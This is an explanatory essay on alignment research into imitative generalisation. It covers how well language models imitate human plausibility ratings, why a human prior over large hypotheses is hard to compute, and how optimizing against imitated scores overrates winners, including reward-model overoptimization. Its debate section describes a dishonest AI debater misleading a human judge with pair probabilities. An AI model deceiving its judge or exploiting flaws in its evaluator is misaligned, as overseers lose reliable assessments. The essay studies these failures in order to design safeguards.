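For the accuracy score, a model's answer is correct if it falls within one standard deviation or 1 point of the average human rating, whichever is larger. Suppose five people rate a meaning 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5. The average is 3.4 and the standard deviation is almost 2, so any answer from 2 to 5 counts as correct, including 3, which nobody chose. If all five had answered 1, only 1 and 2 would count.

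Such splits are common. Islam and Erana found that raters gave the same meaning both a 1 and a 5 in 17 to 18% of items, and that the highest and lowest ratings differed by at least 2 points in about 65%. Models make larger errors on disputed items, but the wider tolerance for those items hides some of this. Wu and colleagues report an average error of 0.96 points on items where the standard deviation of the ratings was at least 1, and 0.77 points on the others.

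The measure is also lenient in general. The embedding system's ratings had a correlation of only 0.11 with people's, yet its accuracy was 0.51. The useful range of the scale therefore starts at about one half, and the winner's 0.93 is further from perfect than it looks. For a search, a tolerance of at least 1 point on a five-point scale is far too wide, because it would overlook small errors that consistently favour one hypothesis across thousands of data points.

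### Testing the claim of human-level ratings

Islam and Erana call COGNAC's ratings "Human-Level" in their title but give no score for a human rater. We can estimate one from the agreement between their raters, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.506, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. If we treat this alpha as the reliability of a single rater, it is almost the same as the 0.5 in the earlier example. There, one more person's ratings correlated with the average of five others at 0.65, and a perfect model reached 0.91. By the same formulas, the average of five new people would reach about 0.84.

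COGNAC's 0.83 is therefore about as good as the average rating of four or five people. The winner's 0.86 corresponds to about seven people, and GPT-4o's 0.731 to slightly fewer than two. The fine-tuned ELECTRA and Qwen models do worse than one person. These figures are rough because the formulas are for ordinary correlations and the competition used rank correlations. But "human-level" seems to understate the ensemble's performance if the standard is a single rater.

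The accuracy scores support a similar conclusion. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 68% of individual people's ratings fall within one standard deviation of the average, and somewhat more do when the tolerance has a minimum of 1 point. GPT-4o scores 79%, which is higher than that.

Averaging an ensemble's ratings partly cancels errors peculiar to one model or prompt. The average can also be a fraction, which matches a human average better than a single model's whole number. When Islam and Erana combined even the three weakest models, the ensemble scored 0.81 on the development set, as good as the best single model. But the official entry used up to 18 model calls for each rating, so the small search described earlier, with 100 million likelihood ratings, would need up to 1.8 billion calls.

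A model that is as good as five people on average can still make errors that the five together wouldn't. In one story, the library context made it clear that "shelved" meant "placed on a shelf". A model that Wu and colleagues tested gave the highest rating, 5, to the meaning "hold back to a later time", which people had rated 1.4 on average. One person might misread the story in this way, but the other four would bring the average down, whereas a search that relies on one model has no other ratings to correct the error.

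### The Alternative Annotator Test

A correlation doesn't settle whether a model is good enough to replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that gives a yes or no answer. It needs at least three human raters and typically 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Set one rater aside. For each item, measure how well that rater's answer agrees with the remaining raters' answers, and how well the model's answer does. For categories, the measure is the share of remaining raters who gave the same answer. For numerical ratings, it is the typical distance from their ratings.
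2. Count the items on which the model did at least as well as the excluded rater, and the items on which the rater did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share of items is higher than the rater's share minus a margin ε, which allows for the lower cost of using a model.
4. Repeat this for every rater, and adjust for having run several tests.
5. Accept the model if it passes against at least half of the raters.

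For a single rater, let d be 1 on an item where the rater did better, −1 where the model did better, and 0 for a tie. With n items, an average d̄ and a standard deviation s, the test statistic is

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

and a sufficiently negative t means that the model passes.

The choice of margin can decide whether the model passes. Suppose that on 100 items the rater does better on 20, the model does better on 18, and they tie on 62, so d̄ is 0.02 and s is 0.62. With a margin of 0.1, t is −1.3 and the model fails (p = 0.10). With a margin of 0.2, t is −2.9 and it passes easily (p = 0.002). Calderon and colleagues use a margin of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. This makes sense for research budgets, because experts cost more. It is awkward for a search, because it allows a model to fall further short of the raters whose judgment is most valuable.

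The verdict also depends on how well the raters agree. Suppose they disagree so much that ties become rare, with the excluded rater doing better on 45 items and the model on 43. The average difference is still 0.02, but s rises to 0.94, and p is 0.03 even with a margin of 0.2. If the other two raters in a group of three give the same result, the model fails after the adjustment for several tests. It fails because the comparison is noisier, since its average performance relative to people hasn't changed. Calderon and colleagues regard such a failure as a useful warning that the instructions or the raters may be at fault, or that the task is inherently subjective.

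In experiments with six models and ten datasets, at least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some choice of prompt. Results also varied within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed when they rated colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. Developers would therefore need to test M_prior on each kind of hypothesis it will rate.

To pass, a model only has to agree with the other raters about as well as one person does. In the earlier example, a single rating had an error of 1.8 nats even before any shared bias, so a model with errors of that size could pass. A search requires something close to the average rating. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always gave this average would do at least as well as every rater on every item.

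### A margin that widens with disagreement

The original test only works if the same people rate every item, which is impractical for a large set of hypotheses. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement. Their version draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one of them with the model's rating, and measures how much the agreement among the three changes. It repeats this on many random samples of the items. With panels of three, the default margin is

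ε = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

The model may lower human agreement by 0.01 if that agreement is 0.9, and by 0.05 if it is 0.5. The margin therefore widens as people disagree more, and if they disagree enough, even a useless model can pass. In simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but started to pass below that. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

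One study tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, models passed the study's test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When each model used its best prompt, the number rose to 95. The CIFAR-10H dataset has correct labels, which can be used to check the test itself. On this dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

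ChaosNLI, which has 100 judgments per item on what follows from a sentence, is the dataset closest to plausibility ratings. Human agreement on it is only 0.28, so agreement can fall to about 0.21 and stay within the margin. When a model's rating replaced one of the three human ratings, average agreement was between 0.23 and 0.32 for all 11 text models, including one with 3 billion parameters. A model also has to clear the margin with statistical confidence, so not all 11 necessarily passed. When people agree so little, it is hard to tell a weak model from a strong one by this measure.

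Models can fail to match human agreement even when it is high. On a dataset called Loneliness, agreement among people was 0.90. Replacing one human rating with a model's lowered it to 0.61 or less, and none of the models passed the test.

### Plausibility near the boundary

*STRIVE* applies the idea of the Alternative Annotator Test to plausibility. Its sentences come in sets of four that differ only in who performs an action. In one set, a goalie, a referee, a hockey player and a ballerina each catch a soccer ball on a soccer field. These are meant to be clearly plausible, somewhat plausible, somewhat implausible and clearly implausible, respectively. The eight annotators were undergraduate researchers in psycholinguistics, so they were probably more careful than most people hired online.

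The main measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The average kappa between pairs of human raters was 0.529. If the raters used the four grades equally often, they would agree by chance 25% of the time, and this kappa would mean that they gave the same grade about 65% of the time.

*STRIVE* doesn't count how many raters a model beats. It compares the average kappa between the model and each person with the average kappa between people, and resamples the data 10,000 times to see how uncertain the difference is. A model passes if the 5th percentile of that difference is above −0.05. Two of the six models passed. GPT-5.1 passed only when it reasoned before answering, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed only when it didn't. (An appendix says that GPT-5.1 alone passed, which contradicts the appendix's own table.)

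The published percentiles show how the result would change with other margins. Taking each model in whichever setting suits it best:

| Margin | Models that pass |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | None |
| 0.04 | GPT-5.1 |
| 0.05, the margin used | GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| 0.06 | Those two and Qwen3-30B |
| 0.08 | All except Qwen3-4B |
| 0.13 | All six |

Five of the six models differ so little that the choice between a margin of 0.04 and 0.08 in kappa determines how many of them count as human substitutes. Kappa has no natural margin. For a search, a better starting point would be the size of rating error that could change which hypothesis wins.

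Overall agreement also doesn't show where the mistakes are. GPT-5.1 with reasoning, the best evaluator, correctly graded 28 of the 30 clearly plausible sentences and 28 of the 30 clearly implausible ones, but 17 of the 30 somewhat implausible sentences and only 9 of the 30 somewhat plausible ones. It could still pass because people also disagree about these sentences. The sentences meant to be somewhat implausible had an average human rating of 2.58, about halfway between "Somewhat Plausible" (2) and "Somewhat Implausible" (3), and their ratings varied more than those of any other group.

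GPT-5.1 correctly classified 104 of the 120 sentences as plausible or implausible, so most of its grading errors were off by one grade, such as "clearly plausible" for "somewhat plausible". That is good enough for a two-way classification, but a prior model needs more precise ratings because a search adds them to the likelihoods, and a one-grade error may change the total by several nats.

In *STRIVE*, reasoning before answering improved models' agreement with people in nearly every comparison. But when Islam and Erana tested ten models on the ambiguous words, step-by-step prompts lowered the combined score of six. They suggest that such prompts make models too analytical to match people's intuitions. The two findings may be compatible, because *STRIVE*'s raters were trained in the subject and typically spent almost three hours on the sentences, so their answers may have been more deliberate.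 If so, developers would have to choose the amount of reasoning to suit the raters, and check it again whenever the raters changed.

### Using a model's own probabilities

A language model assigns a log probability to any text, so it can be used to rank sentences without rating data. *STRIVE* tested this with Qwen3-30B by ranking the four sentences in each set by log probability. This put 41% of the sentences in the right grade, compared with 25% for guessing.

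A sentence's probability is a flawed measure of plausibility because it partly reflects how common the words are. A sentence about a doctor gets a higher probability than the same sentence about someone in a rarer job, whether or not doctors do the thing described. To reduce this effect, *STRIVE* also measured the probability of the job title alone, after the model had read the scene. This raised the figure to 48%. Asking a model for a grade worked better, with 58% for the weakest model tested and 68% for GPT-5.1.

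*STRIVE* cites a 2024 study by Kauf and colleagues that found the opposite, that log probabilities were more reliable than direct questions. That study used older models, and newer ones may be better at answering questions about plausibility. In either case, a sentence's log probability measures how likely someone is to write it, while M_prior needs the log probability people would give to the sentence being true. These differ because people often write things that nobody believes and seldom write what is obvious.

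### When models agree with each other

A single model is unreliable on borderline cases, and a majority vote among several did worse than the best of them when *STRIVE* tested this on the 30 somewhat implausible sentences. The test used 11 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The vote of the six better combinations was right 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the best of the six. The vote of the other five was right 33% of the time, compared with 47% for the best of those five.

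Voting helps most when the combinations make different mistakes, but the errors of the six better ones had an average correlation of 0.49, and all 11 got the same five sentences wrong. Each of those six was also right only 43 to 57% of the time, which further limited how much voting could help.

COGNAC and *STRIVE* combined their models differently, which may explain why *STRIVE*'s result seems to conflict with COGNAC's success. COGNAC averaged numerical ratings to predict an average, which removes errors that the models don't share. *STRIVE* had its models vote on a single exact grade, which discards any sign that several models were undecided between two grades. Neither method can remove an error that all the models make, and adding more models that share the error doesn't help, just as adding human raters doesn't remove a bias they share.

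Agreement between models can also be weaker than it looks. *STRIVE* compared GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-30B as judges of 235 complete sets of sentences. When Qwen gave a set the top grade, GPT-5.1 did too in 81.5% of cases (confidence interval 73.6 to 87.5%). But GPT-5.1 gave the top grade to 178 of the 235 sets, or 76%, so it would agree with Qwen about 76% of the time even if Qwen picked sets at random. *STRIVE* argues that the agreement can't be chance because the interval excludes 50%, but the interval includes the actual chance rate of 76%. Over all 235 sets, the counts give a kappa of only 0.12. The top grade also required the people described to look different from each other, which the human raters couldn't judge consistently either, so some of the disagreement may have nothing to do with plausibility.

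Consistency within one model is even weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues' embedding system gives the same rating every time it is given the same story, yet its ratings have a correlation of only 0.11 with people's. A developer who checks only whether M_prior repeats its ratings, or whether two versions of it agree, could easily accept a model that rates hypotheses quite differently from people, so the check has to use new human ratings.

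### From soccer balls to hypotheses

These tests use stories of at most five sentences and single sentences about everyday events. They require common knowledge, such as what goalies do, which any model trained on a large amount of ordinary text will also have learned. Hypotheses in a search may concern subjects that few people have written about, or on which the written record is mostly wrong, so success on these tests is weak evidence that a model can judge those hypotheses well.

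Another problem arises when the model has been trained on information about the data. In Christiano's example, D contains forecasts from the last few years, and a large language model's training text may describe how those years turned out. If M_prior rates hypotheses higher because they fit those events, the score counts the same evidence twice, once in the prior and again in the likelihood. Testing on the everyday sentences can't reveal this problem because they come with no separate body of data.

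The ambiguous-word task resembles the likelihood question because raters take a story as given and judge what a word means in it. But they never have to accept a premise as absurd as the white-pixel rule. A model could do well on the stories even if its knowledge of dogs still influenced its ratings under that rule.

The tests also measure order or grades, not log probabilities, so the results at the ends of the scale overstate how useful the models are for a search. GPT-5.1 could put the ballerina in the bottom grade even if it couldn't distinguish between her being a hundred times less likely than the goalie to catch the ball and a million times less likely.

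The stated odds and urn comparisons that help estimate β would also make a more useful test. Researchers could report the model's average error in nats at each level of plausibility, and whether it tends to overrate long or well-argued hypotheses. They would have to keep entire kinds of hypothesis out of training, as SemEval did with its ambiguous words, because a search is likely to reach kinds that nobody has rated.

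## Hypotheses too large for a person to rate

Developers can collect ratings only for hypotheses that people are able to judge, such as a few pages of background assumptions. But someone who relies on a few pages may predict less well than a network trained directly on billions of examples, and M_test only copies that person. Developers who want imitative generalisation to compete with ordinary training therefore have a reason to make z much larger. Christiano imagined a full library of books, or a text trillions of words long that a separate model produces piece by piece on request. Nobody could read all of such a hypothesis, so M_prior would have no human rating to imitate.

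*Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that a library-sized hypothesis causes less trouble for the likelihood than for the prior. To label a photograph of a dog, a rater needs to look up only the passages about similar dogs. The rater could get the label wrong if a passage elsewhere in the library qualified the ones they had read, but the task is small enough to manage. The prior concerns the whole library, so a rater can't assess it by rating a few passages.

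### The probability that every statement is true

Christiano described the prior as the probability that the background material is true. Geoffrey Irving, one of the originators of debate, examined what this means for a very large z in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), written with Shah and Hubinger. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains and extends their argument. It starts with a generative model, M_z, that can output any of the statements in z. On the most literal reading, the prior is the probability that all of them are true together:

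P(z) = P(s₁ and s₂ and … and s_k)

If z contains 1,000 independent statements and a person is 99% sure of each, P(z) is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, a log prior of about −10 nats. A prior this low is not a problem by itself, because the search only compares hypotheses, and a useful library could easily raise the log likelihood by 10 nats.

The prior P(z) of a hypothesis made up of 1,000 statements, each 99% likely to be true, depends heavily on how the statements are related. If they are independent, P(z) is 0.99^1000, and its log is about −10 nats. If they are all rewordings of one claim, they are true or false together, so P(z) is 0.99 and its log is about −0.01 nats. A person who rates the statements one at a time gives 99% every time in both cases, even though the two log priors differ by about 10 nats.

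Under the literal reading, a single statement that is certainly false, such as one that contradicts itself, also makes P(z) zero, however good the rest of the library is. Irving suggested that M_z should attach a probability to each statement, and that people should be able to ask it to explain the terms it uses. M_z could then give a doubtful claim a low probability instead of asserting it. But the formula above would no longer apply, because z would be a set of beliefs with degrees of confidence, and people would need another way to rate the whole set.

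### Rebuilding the whole from small groups

People form overall opinions of long texts, such as books. According to Irving, they support these opinions with arguments that each use only a few statements, because a person can keep track of how a few statements bear on each other. He therefore considered assuming that, for some fixed n, the probabilities of all groups of n statements are enough to compute P(z), which would make a large z manageable.

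Rating statements in groups of two or three would suit imitation well, because people can rate texts that short and M_prior would again have human ratings to learn from. The model would still be needed because there are too many groups for people to rate them all. A z with 1,000 statements contains 499,500 pairs, which would take one person about two years of full-time work at 30 seconds each, and it contains more than 166 million groups of three.

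Unfortunately, the assumption is false as it stands. *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows this with a fair four-sided die. Let event A be a roll of 1 or 2, and event B a roll of 1 or 3. Now compare two choices for a third event, C. In the notes the second choice is a roll of 1 alone, which has a probability of 1/4, so ratings of single events would already distinguish the cases. Making it a roll of 1 or 4 removes that clue:

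| Group | C is a roll of 2 or 3 | C is a roll of 1 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one event | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A and B | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A and C | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B and C | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All three | 0 | 1/4 |

No roll satisfies all three events in the left-hand column, but a roll of 1 satisfies all three in the right-hand column. A model that perfectly imitated human ratings of single events and pairs would give the same outputs in both cases, so no formula that uses only those outputs can be right in both.

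The same pattern can occur in ordinary statements. Suppose z is the statement that the first of two dogs is a husky, the second is a husky, and exactly one of them is a husky. Any two of these claims are compatible, but all three together are impossible.

Rating larger groups of statements doesn't remove the problem. Suppose z consists of 20 statements about 19 dogs, each of which has an independent 50% chance of being a husky. The first 19 statements are that dog 1 is a husky, dog 2 is a husky, and so on, and the last is that the number of huskies among them is odd. All 20 can be true, with a probability of about 1 in 524,000. If "odd" is changed to "even", they can't all be true. Any 19 of the 20 statements have exactly the same joint probability in both versions, so a rater has to consider all 20 together to notice the difference.

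One might hope that this happens only with coin-toss probabilities, and that pair ratings would be enough for statements that are nearly certain. They aren't. Suppose again that z has 1,000 statements, each 99% likely, and that every pair has a joint probability of 0.9801, just as it would if they were independent. Here are three ways the errors in z could be distributed, with the false statements falling at random places in the text:

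| Number of false statements in z | Each statement true | Each pair true | All true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies as if the statements were independent | 0.99 | 0.9801 | 0.00004 |
| None (9% of the time), 10 (1%) or 11 (90%) | 0.99 | 0.9801 | 0.09 |
| Always 6, 10 or 14 | 0.99 | 0.9801 | 0 |

The probabilities in the last row are about 31% for 6 false statements, 38% for 10 and 31% for 14. The log prior differs by 7.6 nats between the first two rows and is minus infinity in the last. People who rated every statement and every pair with perfect accuracy would give the same ratings in all three rows.

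### From huskies to tomatoes

Irving considered the related assumption that once we know whether n neighbours of a statement are true, the remaining statements give no further information about it. If that held for a small n, people could rate each statement alongside its neighbours and ignore the rest of the library.

His argument against it uses a sequence of gradually changing sentences. In the first, a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. In the next, the husky is very similar to a wolf, then "large" becomes "big", and then the dog is closely related to wolves. After many more small steps, the sequence ends with "Ripe tomatoes are usually red". Adjacent sentences are almost sure to be true or false together, but the first and last are unrelated. Because we can always insert more steps, a statement can have far more than n close relatives. We can't sort the statements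 into separate clusters either, because a sentence partway between two clusters would be related to both.

Bowman and colleagues produced sequences like this in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*. Their language model encoded each sentence as a point in a continuous space, and they decoded points along the line between two sentences. The intermediate sentences were almost always grammatical and often stayed on one topic over short stretches. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that there are only so many grammatical sentences of a given length, so nobody can insert steps forever, although tens or hundreds of related statements would be enough to defeat a small n. It also points out that one sequence went directly from "i can't do it" to "i can do it". If z contained both of these contradictory sentences, its literal prior would be zero.

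The argument is weaker than it looks, because a statement can be correlated with hundreds of others and still depend on them only through its immediate neighbours. Suppose the sentences form a chain in which each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Ratings of single statements and adjacent pairs then determine the whole:

P(z) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₂) × …

If the first statement is 99% likely and each later one is 99.9% likely given those before it, 1,000 statements have a joint probability of 0.36, which is a log probability of about −1 nat.

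Real paraphrases probably don't form a chain, though. A hundred descriptions of a husky all depend on what huskies look like, and each one that proves true gives us a little more evidence about that, even after we have checked several of its neighbours. Irving's conclusion is therefore plausible, but the shared subject matter supports it more than the number of similar sentences does. Even a perfect chain would require very precise ratings. If raters said 99.8% where they should say 99.9%, the log prior would fall from −1 nat to −2, and few people can tell those two percentages apart by feel.

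### Rating a change to z

Barnes's suggestion that people judge changes to z avoids asking for a rating of the whole. If a search adds a statement s to z, the change in the log prior is

log P(z and s) − log P(z) = log P(s | z)

So the rater only has to say how likely s is if everything already in z is true. Adding up these ratings along a series of changes gives the difference between any two hypotheses.

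A person can rate a change to a large hypothesis z without reading all of it if they know which parts matter. For example, a rater who has read that both dogs are huskies will reject the addition "exactly one of them is a husky", but a rater who has seen only the claim about the first dog will rate it at 1/2. In a large library, a model would have to select the passages for the rater to see, and M_prior would learn how people rate a change given those passages. If the selection misses the decisive passage, the human rating is wrong for the full z, and M_prior will be wrong too even if it imitates that rating perfectly.

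Small errors also add up. If 1,000 changes separate two hypotheses and each rating has an independent random error of 0.1 nats, the total is typically off by about 3 nats. If every rating is 0.1 nats too high, the total is 100 nats too high. Such a consistent bias is a realistic worry, given the conjunction fallacy. Adding up ratings of individual changes is therefore more trustworthy for comparing two versions of the same library that differ in a few statements than for comparing two libraries with different contents.

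Developers can catch some mistakes without knowing the right answer. Adding s and then t should change the log prior by the same total as adding t and then s, so if the totals differ, at least one rating is wrong. Matching totals are weaker evidence that the ratings are right, because a rater who ignores the rest of z will also produce them. Barnes said she wasn't sure how much of an obstacle interactions between claims would be in practice.

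### Raters with help from models

Christiano planned to have models do most of the reading when z is something people can't read. In a debate over whether z is plausible, each model would quote small parts of it to the human judge. Alternatively, models could recursively break the question into smaller ones until each is simple enough for a person to answer. M_prior would then learn to predict the verdicts that people reach with this help.

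Debate seems well suited to finding a single bad statement, because one model searches the library for a contradiction and the person only has to recognise it. It is harder to see how a debate would settle how 1,000 mildly doubtful statements are related. One side could argue that they represent 1,000 separate risks of error, and the other that they all depend on the same small risk. In the earlier example, these two positions differed by 10 nats, and the judge would have to decide between them from a few quotations.

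A dishonest debater can also exploit the small-group assumption. In the impossible version of the die example, it could cite the pair probabilities of 1/4 as evidence that all three events might well occur together. Shah thought developers could either prevent models from using the assumption where they know it fails, or establish that a fairly simple counterargument always exists. The counterargument is simple for the two dogs, because the honest debater can list the three claims side by side. For 19 dogs it involves all 20 statements, but it is still short because a rule about odd and even numbers is easy to explain. Nobody has shown that every misleading pattern can be explained so briefly.

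*Notes on Learning the Prior* proposes studying which patterns of dependence make the assumption fail. If researchers could describe these patterns well, they might be able to train M_z to avoid producing them, or prove that the rebuttals are always much simpler than the false arguments. The research question is clear, but researchers are still far from a working method for rating a library.

Christiano hoped that judging priors would require only slightly more of debate than answering questions correctly already does, though he acknowledged that it was a particularly challenging case. Relying on debate also makes M_prior harder to check. Developers can compare M_prior with people's own ratings when people can rate a hypothesis unaided, but when people need a debate to form an opinion, a held-out check shows only that M_prior predicts how new debates would end. If debates reliably favour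 the wrong side on some kind of z, M_prior can pass the check by learning to favour that side too.

### Safety margins

Irving and Shah agreed that researchers need to understand how the small-group assumption fails, so they know what safety margins to add. One could, for example, let a hypothesis win only if its lead exceeds the largest error the assumption is likely to cause.

Ratings of small groups set an upper limit on P(z), because z can't be more probable than any group of statements within it. A single pair of contradictory statements is therefore enough to reject z. In the example with 1,000 statements, the pair ratings imply that P(z) is at most 0.09, whatever the dependencies. But they set no lower limit above zero, so accurate ratings of small groups can show that z is implausible but not that it is plausible. A finite margin requires further knowledge about which dependencies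 occur in practice, and no one has yet supplied it.

In a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving said the problem was hard to avoid altogether because, if part of a model's knowledge is statistical, any account of it that people can understand will need some simplifying assumption. He saw two routes to safety. Either the probabilities computed from small groups are close enough to what the model detects for the safety margins to cover the difference, or researchers find a way to get models to report their knowledge and can restrict a model to acting only on knowledge that people can interpret.

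### Hypotheses that resemble a network

About a year after his original post, Christiano wrote that he had moved away from the idea of a huge text that a second model condenses. He now expected that z would have to reflect "something more like the structure of the unaligned neural network", meaning the network trained directly on D. In *Learning the smooth prior*, Irving likewise thought z would probably end up being a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Notes on Learning the Prior* asks whether anything that doesn't preserve the structure of those weights could match the network's performance.

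A hypothesis stored as network weights poses a more basic problem for the human prior than length does, because a person can disagree with a sentence in a text library but has no opinion on whether a certain weight should be 0.37. People could rate a network only if someone attached explanations to its parts. Suppose one part of a dog classifier responds to white pixels in the lower half of a picture and makes the answer "husky" more likely. A rater who read that explanation would reject the part, just as they would reject the same rule in writing. If the explanation said that the part responds to fur, they would accept it. The rating is therefore useful only if the explanation is accurate. Testing that requires experiments on the network, such as showing it pictures of snow with no dog, rather than asking people how plausible the explanation sounds.

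Interpretability research aims to produce accurate explanations of this kind. Barnes noticed a "moderate convergence" between imitative generalisation and microscope AI, Chris Olah's idea of training a network and then extracting what it has learned in a form people can understand. Imitative generalisation instead searches directly among forms people can understand. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that if z has to mirror the weights anyway, imitative generalisation may amount to microscope AI. Its author was unsure whether to keep working on the prior or switch to interpretability.

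After such a merger, people would still have to recognise which of the extracted rules, like the one about white pixels, are unlikely to hold on new questions. But a large network has many parts, and what one part contributes often depends on others. If people rate the explanations a few at a time, developers still have to combine those ratings into one prior for the whole network, and the die example applies to explanations as well as to sentences.

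## What happens when a search looks for the hypothesis the model rates highest

A search can return a poor hypothesis even if people can rate every candidate and the models imitating them match their ratings well on average. The search picks the hypothesis that the models score highest out of thousands or millions. A hypothesis can score highly because it is good or because the models overrate it, and the one the search picks is usually both good and overrated.

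### Why the models overrate the winner

Let S(z) be a hypothesis's score on the true human ratings, and let M(z) be its imitated score. Assume the imitators are unbiased, so the error M(z) − S(z) averages zero for every hypothesis. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that, on average, M(z) still exceeds S(z) for the hypothesis with the highest M(z).

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The search returns ẑ because it has the highest imitated score, so M(ẑ) is at least M(z*). The hypothesis z* has the highest true score, so S(ẑ) is at most S(z*). Therefore

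M(ẑ) − S(ẑ) ≥ M(z*) − S(z*)

The right-hand side averages zero because the errors don't affect which hypothesis is z*. The left-hand side is how much the models overrate the winner, so its average can't be below zero. This average is above zero whenever errors sometimes change which hypothesis wins.

The effect is largest when all the hypotheses are equally good, because the winner is then the one with the largest positive error. If the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the models overrate the highest-rated of three hypotheses by 0.85 nats on average and the highest-rated of ten by 1.54. The average rises to about 3.2 nats for 1,000 hypotheses, a factor of 25 in the odds, and to about 4.9 nats for a million, a factor of 130. A held-out check on random hypotheses would not reveal this, because the errors in that sample would average zero and typically be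 smaller than 1 nat.

The error may also be larger than 1 nat, because the score adds up thousands of likelihood ratings. If M_L makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats on each of 10,000 data points, the total error has a standard deviation of 5 nats, and the highest-rated of 1,000 equally good hypotheses scores about 16 nats too high.

Smith and Winkler point out that the overestimate is smaller when the errors are positively correlated, because a shared error cancels out when hypotheses are compared. But if the models overrate all hypotheses written in a certain style, the search will tend to choose hypotheses in that style.

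### When some hypotheses really are better

Larger differences between the hypotheses' true values weaken the curse. Smith and Winkler considered three options whose true values are evenly spaced, with errors of standard deviation 1. At a spacing of 1, the best option gets the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the highest estimate is too high by 0.54 on average. At a spacing of 3, those figures are 98% and 0.07. They come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their article. The original article made the problem look smaller, giving an overestimate of 0.22 at a spacing of 1.

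In a large pool, suppose the true scores are normal with standard deviation s and the errors are normal with standard deviation e. The expected true score of a hypothesis with imitated score M is then

average + (M − average) × s² / (s² + e²)

If s and e are equal, half of the winner's lead over the average hypothesis is error. With both at 1 nat, the leads over the average are:

| Hypotheses searched | Winner's imitated lead | Winner's true lead | True lead of the best hypothesis, z* |
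|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 nats | 1.1 nats | 1.5 nats |
| 1,000 | 4.6 nats | 2.3 nats | 3.2 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 nats | 3.4 nats | 4.9 nats |

With errors like these, a longer search still finds better hypotheses, but the top-rated hypothesis's score becomes more misleading and the gap between that hypothesis and z* grows. Developers should therefore discount the score, but they have no reason to stop searching early.

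### Rare large errors

That conclusion depends on errors following a normal distribution, in which very large errors almost never happen. Suppose the models also overrate 1 hypothesis in 10,000 by 15 nats, perhaps because it contains a phrase they process incorrectly. This raises the average squared error only from 1 to 1.02, and a random held-out sample of 1,000 hypotheses has a 90% chance of including no such case. A search over a million hypotheses will include about 100, and one of them will almost certainly have the highest rating. Its imitated lead is about 18.5 nats, but its true lead is only 1.8, compared with 3.4 without the rare errors.

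In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out what happens to the expected true score as a search selects for ever higher imitated scores. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. When a sum of two independent heavy-tailed variables is very large, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it. So if errors have a much heavier tail than true scores and are independent of them, an extremely high imitated score almost always comes from an extreme error. The expected true score then falls back to the average of the whole pool, so the search does no better on average than picking at random. If the errors have light enough tails and are independent of the true scores, and the true scores have no upper limit, the expected true score rises without limit.

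Researchers scored tens of thousands of texts with two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Most of the scores were roughly normally distributed, though the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. This suggests that the models' errors are light-tailed, but the researchers measured only the scores, not the errors. They also doubt that the errors are independent of the texts' quality in practice.

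### Texts unlike anything people rated

Everything described so far can happen within the pool of hypotheses on which developers trained and checked the imitators, but a search can also leave that pool. If raters saw only two-page hypotheses, M_prior may have learned that more detail makes a hypothesis more believable, which could be true up to two pages. A search that keeps adding detail to raise the rating may end with 20 pages of invented detail, for which the model's ratings have no connection to the ratings people would give.

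The remedies differ, so developers need to know which problem they have. To find out, they can generate random variations of the hypothesis the search has reached and have people rate them before the models score any. If the models' ratings are right on average but the top-scoring variation is overrated, the cause is selection. If the models overrate the variations as a group, the search has reached hypotheses that the models can't rate accurately.

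### Experiments with a gold-standard reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the classic experiment on optimising against a learned reward model. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers to prompts and set aside a tenth of the comparisons for validation. On the rest, they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which answer the gold model would rate higher.

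They then optimised answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score. One method, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest. The other, reinforcement learning, trains the model that writes the answers. They measured how far each had moved from the original model's answers by the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold scores followed two curves:

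best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the answers are no better than the original model's. The proxy's own score keeps rising, so it can't be used to detect the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

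Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of any size did hardly better than chance, which suggests that a few hundred ratings may be too few to train M_prior.

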